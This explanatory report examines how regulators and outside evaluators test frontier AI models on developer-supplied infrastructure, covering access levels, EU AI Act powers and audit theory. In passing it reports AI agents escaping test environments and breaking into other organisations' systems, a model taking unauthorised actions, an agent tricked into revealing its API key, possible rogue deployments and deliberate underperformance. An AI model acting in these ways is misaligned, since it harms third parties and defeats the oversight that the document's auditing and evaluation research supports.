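# Regulator independence when examining AI models on developer-supplied infrastructure

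## What an examiner borrows from the developer, and why

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current AI can do, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers test these models for dangerous abilities, and outsiders increasingly do too. "Examiner" here means any of these outsiders, including regulators, experts they appoint, government institutes and private evaluators.

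An examiner seldom has a copy of the model, which runs on servers that the developer controls. The examiner also relies on the developer for access, software, data, computing budget, staff and schedule. Together these make up developer-supplied infrastructure. This reliance matters because an outside examination is worth little without independent judgment, which means that the examiner chooses its own questions, methods and evidence, and can state its conclusion without the developer's approval.

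A regulator can compel a developer to give it access to a model, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act, while a voluntary evaluator has only the access that a contract grants it. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have also relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Most published experience comes from voluntary evaluators and these institutes, so any account of how a regulator would fare is partly extrapolation.

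### One examination, from request to report

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model could help a person without training in biology make a dangerous pathogen. The developer sets the dates for access, usually based on the planned release. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show compliance with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. However, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. It also reports that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new methods, build their own test software or repeat tests that failed.

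The developer also supplies the model. It saves many versions, or checkpoints, during training, and later adds protections: training that teaches the model to refuse, and classifiers, which are separate filters that screen questions and answers. Testing the protected version shows whether it refuses, but to find out what the model knows, the regulator needs a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes supplying models with and without protections to organisations testing for biological and cyber risks. It also describes a panel of experts who tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model to judge how far a novice could get with its help. But the developer may keep changing the model during the test, and the version that evaluators receive may differ considerably from the one customers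 get. Unless the regulator has a way to check, it therefore has to trust the developer about model identity, i.e. whether the model under examination is the one that the developer uses or releases.

The regulator also needs a way to run the model. The developer could hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that the regulator could run the model itself. Usually, though, the regulator sends requests through an API, an interface to a model running on the developer's servers. The developer could then in principle read every test question, such as one about growing a virus, and learn what the regulator is looking for. OpenAI says it offers outside testers "zero-data retention" where they need it, meaning it does not store the exchanges.

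Many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A model that searches the literature and plans laboratory work over many steps needs a harness, the software that gives it tasks, tools and memory and records the results. The regulator may write its own harness or borrow the developer's. The choice can change the results considerably, even for the same model, because elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, depends partly on the harness. Developers also often pay for long runs by giving the examiner API credits, and so decide how many runs the examiner can afford.

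Each run leaves a transcript, a record of the model's inputs, reasoning, actions and answers. Some developers show outsiders the model's full reasoning, and others show only a summary. This matters for the biological question because a wrong answer about a culture medium may come from ignorance, a trained refusal or deliberate underperformance, and an examiner may be able to tell which only by reading the reasoning. Engineers at the developer can explain odd results, say which virology texts they kept out of the training data, and disclose what their own tests found. Sometimes they disclose very little. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI attested to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

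A contract may also give the developer a redaction right over the examiner's report, which is the power to remove information before publication. The illustrative contract excerpts that OpenAI has published go further, requiring the evaluator to submit its work for review and written approval before any publication. They also define OpenAI's confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models and whatever the evaluator discovered by using them. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it points to reports by METR and two other private evaluators, Apollo Research and Irregular, that were published after such a review. A regulator would not normally sign a contract of this kind, but it would still want the developer to check the report for trade secrets and, in this case, for details that could help someone make a pathogen.

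### Four dependencies

What the regulator borrows along the way creates four dependencies: selection, observation, interpretation and publication.

Selection covers everything the developer picks for the examiner, including the checkpoint, the documents and the weeks available. A bad selection is hard to notice from inside the examination, because a regulator given a weaker checkpoint would still see ordinary transcripts and scores. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) rank audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", partly by how far the auditor relies on information from the company. They put the best current practice at the lowest level. An auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge the upper two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Several of them work for evaluators, who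 would gain from deeper audits, but their low rating of current practice also applies to their own work.

Observation is what the examiner can see of the model and its surroundings. The examiner often knows what is missing and can report it, for example that it read summaries of the reasoning and not the full text. Readers can discount the conclusion accordingly.

An examiner will find it harder to discount the developer's interpretation of results. When the developer's engineers say that a strange score came from a fault in the test harness, they may well be right, and nobody else may know the system well enough to contradict them. An examiner with its own specialists can at least check the explanation.

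Legal power should help a regulator most with publication, which determines who hears the conclusion. A regulator can act on a finding without the developer's consent, whereas a voluntary evaluator that breaks its contract risks losing access to the next model. Legal power helps less with selecting the model to examine, because the developer's own engineers carry out the order to produce it. Outside the regulatory setting, Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

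Financial auditors have long distinguished independence in fact from independence in appearance, and the same distinction applies to examiners of AI models. An examiner is independent in fact if the developer's interests do not affect its judgment, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect that they do. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as payment or credits, and says that no payment depends on the result; some decline it. An assessor who accepts may judge just as it would have unpaid, but readers cannot verify this. Conversely, a publicly funded institute may look entirely independent but lack independence in fact if it tested only the risks that the developer suggested.

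### Levels of access

"Access to the model" can mean very different things. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it and time, and combine these three aspects into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes what the level below it offers.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | What an examiner can test |
|---|---|---|---|
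| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read answers and reasoning; use checkpoints and helpful-only versions; switch classifiers on and off | Topics left out of the training data; the model's standing instructions; safeguards in use; brief statements about internal test results | Obvious weaknesses and a rough level of capability |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model further on the examiner's own data (fine-tuning); change how it picks words; see the probability of each word and the classifiers' responses | How the developer ran its own tests; settings for tools and for running the model | Abilities that fine-tuning brings out; safeguards under targeted attack; capability, with less random error |
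| AL3, "white-box" | Read and alter the model's internal states; fine-tune with a training goal of the examiner's choice; inspect the classifiers directly | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts | Deliberate underperformance, and dangerous behaviour that questions alone miss |

The first two levels assume at least 20 business days and AL3 assumes more. The step from AL1 to AL2 could be decisive for the biological question, because a model that has learned to avoid virology may answer badly under any prompt, while fine-tuning it on relevant texts may show that it had the knowledge. More information does not make up for shallow access to the model. For example, even an examiner who has the full training data would find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) by asking questions.

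Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 today. They found no case of outside evaluators with white-box access to a closed model, though they worked from public documents and may have missed private arrangements. An examiner's access level doesn't determine where the weights are held. A study of access risks by Hurel and colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes AL3 as including full access to the weights, but Charnock and colleagues note that an API can offer white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

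### The case for examining at the developer's site

Developers have reason to keep model weights on their own infrastructure, because they can cancel a password but nobody can recall a stolen file. In February 2023 Meta distributed its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A leak would be more dangerous if it involved a helpful-only model that gives biological assistance, since no provider could block the thief from using it.

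The LLaMA case is among the examples in Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, who held three workshops and drew on 39 experts. They list seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer made it;
- manipulation of the model;
- bypass of its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
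- stolen credentials;
- access that outlasts the agreed period.

They then rate each type of access against these risks. Permission to read the weights carries a high risk of theft. Permission to change them is the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Permission only to question the model ranks near the bottom but still carries some risk, since someone with enough answers can train an imitation. The remedies include credentials that expire automatically, environments that block any export of data, and a security check on evaluators before they receive access. The ratings are expert judgments, described as indicative, and Google supported the project. The project did not cover regulators, so the ratings provide little evidence of how well a government body would guard a copy.

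Developers take a similar position. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier developers, recommends giving assessors only the information they need, protecting weights and training data, and requiring assessors to show beforehand that they can keep secrets. It, too, leaves out regulatory assessments.

Besides protecting secrets, working at the developer's site lets an examiner learn things that a copy of the model would never reveal. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, together with non-public information such as how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without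 human knowledge. That conclusion concerns the companies' monitoring as much as the models. Examiners may also need the developer's equipment. When OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become after hostile fine-tuning, it asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the necessary infrastructure. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, but OpenAI ran the experiments itself.

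Evaluators also have security failures of their own. In August, METR (2026) described two from earlier that year. In the March incident, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the largely AI-written software silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker prompted an agent to reveal its API key and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material. Borrowed infrastructure helped to hide the theft. The developer had granted the credits free of charge, so no bill limited their use, and METR's staff had grown used to spurious error messages from large runs on unreleased models.

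In May, attackers who may have been seeking access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left open a query tool behind its public transcript viewer. A bug in the tool made it possible to reach unpublished evaluation data. That data mistakenly included some sensitive outputs, a category that covers private models and hidden reasoning. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR saw no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything non-public. To the best of its knowledge, nobody obtained sensitive outputs, keys to unreleased models, or secrets about architecture and training.

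This is METR's own account, although its outside security consultant validated the findings on the March theft. METR also showed the text to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes after their comments, which is a small example of the problem of appearance. Neither incident involved model weights, but an organisation that misplaces transcripts could also misplace a model. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

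Other failures in 2026 concerned containment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third-party evaluation environment and then broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes these incidents to a misconfiguration in that environment. It also mentions a separate incident in which UK AISI deliberately gave a model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. OpenAI (2026) reported that two of its testing partners had also found model activity beyond the intended boundaries. These cases support stricter rules for test environments more than they support keeping weights at the developer's site, because containment has failed there too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several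 of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

### The case for a copy under the examiner's control

An examiner with its own copy of the model could choose when to test, run as many tests as its budget allowed, and try each new technique without asking permission. The developer would not see the questions and could not change the model halfway through. If someone disputed the result a year later, the examiner could repeat the test on the same file. Charnock and colleagues regard such stable access as important for independent replication and as a check on developers who might otherwise report only their best runs. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said in its comments on draft EU rules that testing through an API alone cannot identify some systemic risks, and that access to weights and infrastructure is particularly important for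 finding them.

A regulator that had its own copy of the model would have a fixed file to compare with others. But the developer would still choose which file to deliver, so the regulator would have to establish that it matched the model in use.

A copy of the weights would also come without the classifiers, account checks and monitoring around the commercial product, unless the developer supplied those as well. CAISI's team looked for security weaknesses in the whole of ChatGPT Agent, a product in which a model operates tools. According to OpenAI, early access helped the team understand the system's architecture. A file of weights contains only part of that architecture. The regulator would also need costly hardware and people able to run a frontier model on it. The copy would also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days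 or weeks, as developers change models and the software around them.

Some arrangements give the examiner more control while leaving the weights in place. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer for a period with some of the access that staff have, and secure enclaves (protected areas of a processor) may allow tests in which neither party sees the other's secrets. How much a regulator needs its own copy depends largely on what it is testing. A copy would serve well for testing whether the model contains the knowledge needed to grow a dangerous virus, because that depends on the weights. Whether a customer could get that knowledge out of the product also depends on filters and monitoring that the developer operates, and the regulator would have to test those where they run.

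## What the law lets regulators demand

In the European Union, a regulator can order a developer to give it access to a model's weights. This power comes from *Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission, consolidated text) and the more detailed *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

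### When the Commission can evaluate a model

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. It can do this without showing that earlier answers fell short, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it.

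The Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. A Commission request for access must state the purpose and reasons, the deadline and the possible fines. The developer therefore knows what the examination is about before it supplies the model, which rules out a surprise inspection under this article. The Commission could still test the public product unannounced, as any customer can.

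It is less clear whether the power covers models still in development. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Stan says the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. It also quotes a Commission official as saying the rules would not apply during testing unless a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

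Under the official's reading of the law, the regulator would usually examine models later than the voluntary evaluators, who often test before release. It might also have no right to examine the internal models that METR used for its Frontier Risk Report, at least until one of them caused trouble outside the company. Punto Informatico expects the Commission's reading to lead to legal disputes with the companies.

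### Choosing the model and the access

Once an evaluation starts, the Commission decides what kind of access it gets. Under the implementing regulation, its decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including the deadline. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and may include:

- an API;
- internal access;
- source code;
- model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
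- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is in use.

The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the wording allows it to ask for more. This would include white-box access to closed models, which Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator having. According to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the March 2026 draft already included weights and hosting infrastructure, so both remained in the text after a public consultation in which developers could object.

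The Commission may also set minimum requirements for latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much work it can process in a given time). Without them, a developer could provide everything on the list over a connection too slow for long tests. For example, a regulator might want to test an AI agent on planning laboratory work over several hundred steps, and to repeat the test fifty times. A delay of one minute per step would make each run take many hours.

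More broadly, the developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. This could plausibly cover a low cap on requests, a filter that blocks questions about viruses, or a contract term restricting what the Commission may test. But the developer and the Commission may disagree about what is material, and the Commission has to notice a constraint before it can object. If a filter made answers about virology vaguer, the model would look weak to the examiner, and no error message would reveal the filter. The regulation also does not specify who pays for the computing, although a developer that kept the budget too small would arguably be imposing a constraint.

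The developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline expires. The Commission must then consider whether an extension would harm its investigation. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation limits how long the evaluation can last, so the Commission does not have to accept the week or so that some voluntary evaluators have had.

Regulators have a harder time ensuring that they are examining the right model. The regulation requires the developer to give access to all the necessary elements of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so supplying a weaker substitute would be illegal. But it does not require the developer to prove that the model is the right one, and it names no one to check.

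The Commission could use its other powers to get access to the hosting infrastructure, where its staff could compare the weights under examination with those on the servers that customers use. They could also check the developer's records. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commit to telling the AI Office which versions of a model are on the market or in use and how they differ, and to keeping a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights. But these are the developer's own records, and its engineers would probably have to show the inspectors which servers do what. Comparing the supplied model's answers with those of the public product would be a more independent check, but the product's filters and instructions could explain a difference.

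### Keeping the developer from watching

The regulation addresses the risk that a developer reads the examiner's questions. The Commission may require the developer to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

Here too, nobody is explicitly responsible for verifying compliance. The developer's engineers would switch off the logging, but a request can be recorded in several places, including the API, the safety filters, the servers and the billing system. The Commission could demand access to the infrastructure and search for remaining logs. That would take specialists who know the system well, and even they might miss a copy.

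Switching off logs also creates a security risk, because the developer needs them to notice stolen credentials and to stop an agent that starts attacking other systems. After the escapes of 2026, a regulator might reasonably hesitate to test a capable agent without the developer's monitoring. It could ask for a narrower measure, such as keeping security alerts but not the text of the questions, since the clause allows it to disable logging only to the extent necessary. The Commission would in any case have to keep complete transcripts of its own, because the developer would have none to compare them with in a later dispute.

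The developer may still learn some of the questions if the case moves towards a fine. It then receives the documents that the Commission mentions in its preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted if they keep it secret. Internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel are exempt from disclosure, but the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. It is unclear whether the exemption covers test questions written by an appointed expert who does not sit on the panel. Questions used as evidence in one case may therefore be less useful in the next.

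### Who interprets the results

Article 92 allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf, and these experts could check the developer's explanation of a strange result. The Commission can find them through an open call or a procedure under the EU's financial rules, or by directly appointing members of the scientific panel. When it recruited for the panel, it looked for 60 people who had a PhD or equivalent experience and were independent of any AI provider.

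In judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must take into account:

- any ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources that the expert shares with an AI provider;
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission;
- contracts with the developer under examination, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

A recent contract with a developer does not automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably deliberate, or at least convenient, because the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models gained much of it under agreements with developers. A strict ban could leave the Commission with independent experts who had never tested such a model. However, the Commission has to decide case by case how much a past contract matters, and outsiders may disagree with its decision. It is also unclear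 whether free API credits count as shared resources.

Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout their appointment. The regulation does not restrict where they work afterwards, but EU rules on professional secrecy continue to bind them. The rules are stricter for the outside lawyers and technical experts who read the file for the developer. For three years after the investigation ends, they must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or one of its competitors. An appointed expert who hopes to work for the developer later may be lenient with it, and the rules on past contracts would not cover this.

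The developer can object to an expert by submitting "reasoned observations", but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the legal criteria. This high bar should stop developers from removing critics by raising doubts about them. The Commission may also dismiss an expert if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. The clause on ending an appointment cites the wrong paragraph for the developer's observations.

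Article 92 obliges the developer to supply the information requested, but does not mention interviews with its staff. If the experts find that a model performs unexpectedly badly on virology, they can demand the developer's own test results and an explanation. They may receive a letter approved by lawyers, which would tell them less than an hour with the engineer who trained the model.

### Who hears the conclusion

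If the Commission is considering a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The draft that CMS described allowed 14 days. In urgent cases the Commission can act before formal proceedings begin, for instance by keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement.

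The developer can ask the Commission not to disclose business secrets, but the Commission may require a justification for each document. If the Commission disagrees with the request, the developer has a week to object. The Commission may then issue a reasoned decision and must wait at least another week before disclosing the material. A developer that has the right to redact a voluntary evaluator's report can do so without any such procedure.

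Neither Article 92 nor the rest of the regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. If it tested a model and found no infringement, the public might never learn what it had tested or how. A voluntary evaluator whose terms let it publish its findings could tell readers more than a regulator with access to the weights. The Commission would still be independent in such a case, but outsiders would have little way to judge that.

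### What the Commission has done so far

No Article 92 evaluation was publicly known to have begun by early December 2026. The AI Office had sent requests for information, an earlier step. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Unsatisfactory answers could give the AI Office the first of its two grounds for an evaluation.

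On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked a full picture. She told journalists that it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes did not seem to know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that requests for information always come first and that an investigation was also possible, although Punto Informatico calls the Commission's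 questions an investigation.

In these exchanges, a developer can answer honestly and still leave out an incident that it has not noticed. An evaluation would let the Commission check for itself, but nobody has yet tested the clauses on weights, logging and employee-level access in practice.

The Commission is also trying to rely less on developers' equipment. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, says the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission declined to give details. Its own environment would give it a harness and transcripts that the developer does not control. If it also ran the model there, it would no longer have to trust the developer to switch off logging, but it would have to guard the weights. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has appointed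 a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

### Evaluators whom the developer hires

Private evaluators cannot invoke Article 92. Their position depends on their contracts and, if the developer has signed it, on the Code of Practice. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risks.

Signatories promise to test such a model themselves and to have independent outside evaluators test it too. They may skip the outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment. They may also skip it if they searched early and found no qualified evaluators, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search.

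The Code entitles outside evaluators to the same kinds of resources as the developer's own testing teams. These include, where appropriate, the model's internal activations, its reasoning, the version with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data and earlier test results. They also include a computing budget large enough to repeat runs, and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. But the Code qualifies most of these promises with the words "adequate" or "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels partly because the Code does not define appropriate access.

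The Code protects test questions more firmly before release than afterwards. A developer needs the evaluator's express permission to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of evaluations it arranges as part of its main risk assessment. After release, signatories must also give a number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may store and analyse the results of these tests to assess and reduce risks, but they need permission to train on the questions or answers. An evaluator who wants to reuse a secret set of questions after release would therefore have to negotiate stronger protection than the Code provides. As with the Commission's logging power, the Code does not name anyone to check that the developer keeps its commitments.

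The Code has a similar gap on publication. It protects evaluators who test after release from retaliation if they follow certain rules, and the developer normally may not delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The Code does not set this limit for evaluators the developer hires before release, whose findings could still influence the launch.

The developer also chooses its own evaluators. The Code lists three qualifications for them: technical and subject expertise, good information security, and a promise to protect confidential information. It calls these evaluators "independent", but none of the three qualifications requires financial or personal independence. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on independence standards for evaluators that developers engage. The workshop did not cover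 the experts that the Commission appoints, so the two groups may end up under different rules.

Most of the rules for embedded evaluators are still open. In November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 asked what access evaluators should have and for how long. It also asked on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state what was removed and whether the removal affects the conclusions. Other possible topics included rotation of evaluators and cooling-off periods.

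The AI Office receives some evidence about how developers treat the evaluators they hire. A signatory has to describe the access and resources it gave them, or arrange for the evaluators to send this information to the Office directly. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. Direct reports from evaluators would be more useful to a regulator, because they wouldn't rely on the developer's account of the access and resources it provided.

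### The United States and the United Kingdom

Under the voluntary agreements that CAISI and UK AISI have relied on, an institute can ask a developer to provide a helpful-only model or to stop logging, but it cannot fine a developer that declines.

The White House Accord of September 2026, which President Trump and six technology companies signed, is also voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could check what the companies report about themselves, but unlike Article 92, the Accord does not give a regulator a legal right to examine a model.

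## What theory says about tests run on the examined party's machines

The European Commission can order a developer to supply the right model and switch off its logs, but it may be unable to verify that the developer has complied. Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which an auditor can only send questions to a system that someone else runs. In these studies, the auditor is usually a regulator or a private user, and the system usually makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. The proofs therefore apply only partly to frontier models, but the basic arithmetic applies to any examiner who works through a developer's API.

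### Catching a substituted model

Suppose a developer answers most requests with the model under examination but sends a share q of them to a different one, perhaps because it is cheaper to run. Each request that reaches the other model has a probability d of revealing it, for example through an answer that the right model would almost never give. One request then exposes the substitution with probability qd, and n independent requests expose it at least once with probability

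1 − (1 − qd)^n

If q is 0.05 and d is 0.2, each request has a 1% chance of exposing the substitution. The examiner has a 63% chance of catching it within 100 requests, and about a 95% chance within 300. The value of d for real language models has to be measured experimentally.

This assumes that the examiner's requests are treated like everyone else's. A developer that recognises them, by the account or by the style of the questions, can send them all to the right model. For the examiner, q is then zero, and so is the chance of detection, however many requests it sends. Partial recognition also helps the developer. If it lets the developer send the right model nine in ten of the examiner's requests that would otherwise have gone to a different one, q falls to 0.005 and 300 requests give only a 26% chance of detection. The examiner would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

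Even with logging switched off, a server can identify the examiner's account and route its requests differently. An examiner could avoid this by posing as an ordinary customer, but only if the model is already available to customers.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar formula to a company that keeps the same model but changes some of its answers before the auditor sees them. The company wants to hide that the model violates demographic parity, the condition that two groups, such as men and women, receive positive decisions at the same rate. If the auditor asks 400 questions, split evenly between the groups, the company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers.

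The auditor can plant check questions for which it already knows the model's true answer, perhaps from the public product. If it plants five, and each has an 80% chance of going unrecognised, the formula gives it about a 2% chance of noticing the two changed answers. Godinot and colleagues also used three real datasets to calculate the chance of catching a company that hides half of its unfairness. With 50 check questions, the chance ranged from 1.5% to 68%, and it was lowest where the company had a small gap to hide and one group made up only 8% of the data. The researchers propose a cryptographic method that hides the audit questions in a larger set.

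They also cite a 2025 Reuters report about a company that learned a regulator's questions. Reuters reported that Meta monitored the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted the adverts it found, which made the problem look smaller to the regulators than it was.

An auditor with no check questions can still judge whether the answers look plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) formalises this as a set of models the auditor could reasonably expect to see. For example, an auditor might expect a new version of a frontier model to do at least as well on virology questions as the last one, and investigate if it does worse. These expectations have to be close to the truth, and the auditor should keep them private, since a company that knows them can tailor its answers.

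### Transcripts that the developer chooses

Examiners can also read transcripts of what a model has already done. Suppose an examiner draws 1,000 transcripts at random and finds no failures, such as an agent leaving its test environment. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^1000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the examiner can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

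Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office receives at least five random samples. At the same level of confidence, five clean samples would rule out only failure rates above about 45%, so the Office would need to ask for more to estimate how often something goes wrong.

If the developer chose the 1,000 transcripts, they provide no bound on the failure rate. A developer with a million transcripts, half of them showing failures, could still hand over 1,000 clean ones. It might do so without meaning to mislead anyone. An engineer might leave out runs that crashed because they seem useless, although an agent that broke out of its environment may well have caused some of the crashes.

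Even a random sample covers only the list it is drawn from, so the examiner needs evidence that the list is complete. The examiner should also choose the random numbers itself, after the developer has fixed the list. With a proper sample, the examiner may not have to repeat all of the developer's work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes how an auditor can verify statistics that a model's owner claims while running the model on only a small part of the sample, though the auditor still has to obtain the whole sample.

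### Models that change after the audit

A company could also answer every question honestly and change its model afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies a regulator who wants to measure the demographic parity gap of, say, a lending model. The regulator knows the type of model the company uses and the population of applicants, but not the model itself. After the audit, the company may switch to any other model of the same type that gives the same answers to the questions already asked, since the regulator could discover a changed answer by asking again.

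Yan and Zhang call an audit "manipulation-proof" if its estimate stays within a chosen margin of the truth for every model the company could switch to. Random sampling does not guarantee this. In a version of their example, there are two groups of applicants. The company refuses everyone in one group, and the other group has 200 people. The regulator asks about 100 of the 200 at random, finds that the company approves them all, and correctly infers that it approves nearly everyone in that group. If the company's type of model is flexible enough, the company can then start refusing the other 100, which lowers the group's approval rate from 100% to 50%.

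A regulator can do better by choosing each question in light of the earlier answers. One method from Yan and Zhang tracks every model that fits the answers so far and picks the question that leaves the fewest further questions in the worst case. It stops when all the remaining models have nearly the same gap. No deterministic method needs fewer questions in the worst case, but this one takes too much computation to use in practice. Their randomised method takes less computation but needs somewhat more questions.

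Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a company's models can learn to fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing questions beats random sampling. One answer then reveals nothing about the others, so it doesn't matter which members of a group the auditor asks about, only how many.

One measure of the company's remaining freedom is the distance between the largest and smallest gaps in approval rates it could have between two groups after the audit. The gap can run from −1, where the company approves all of one group and none of the other, to +1 in the reverse case, so the distance is 2 before the audit. The audit reduces that distance by the share of the first group that the auditor has asked about plus the share of the second. Asking about 10% of both groups only reduces it to 1.8.

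Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much such a company can always widen the gap. If a company approves half of the applicants in each of two groups of 1,000, it can favour the first group as much as possible by reversing 1,000 decisions: the 500 refusals in the first group and the 500 approvals in the second. If an auditor has already asked about 200 of those 1,000 people, the company cannot change its decisions on them, but it can reverse the other 800 and create a gap of 80 percentage points. In general, the gap can grow by at least (N − B)/s, where N is the number of decisions worth reversing, B is the number of questions and s is the size of the larger group. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with real classifiers, the gap grew by less than this because those models could not fit every pattern.

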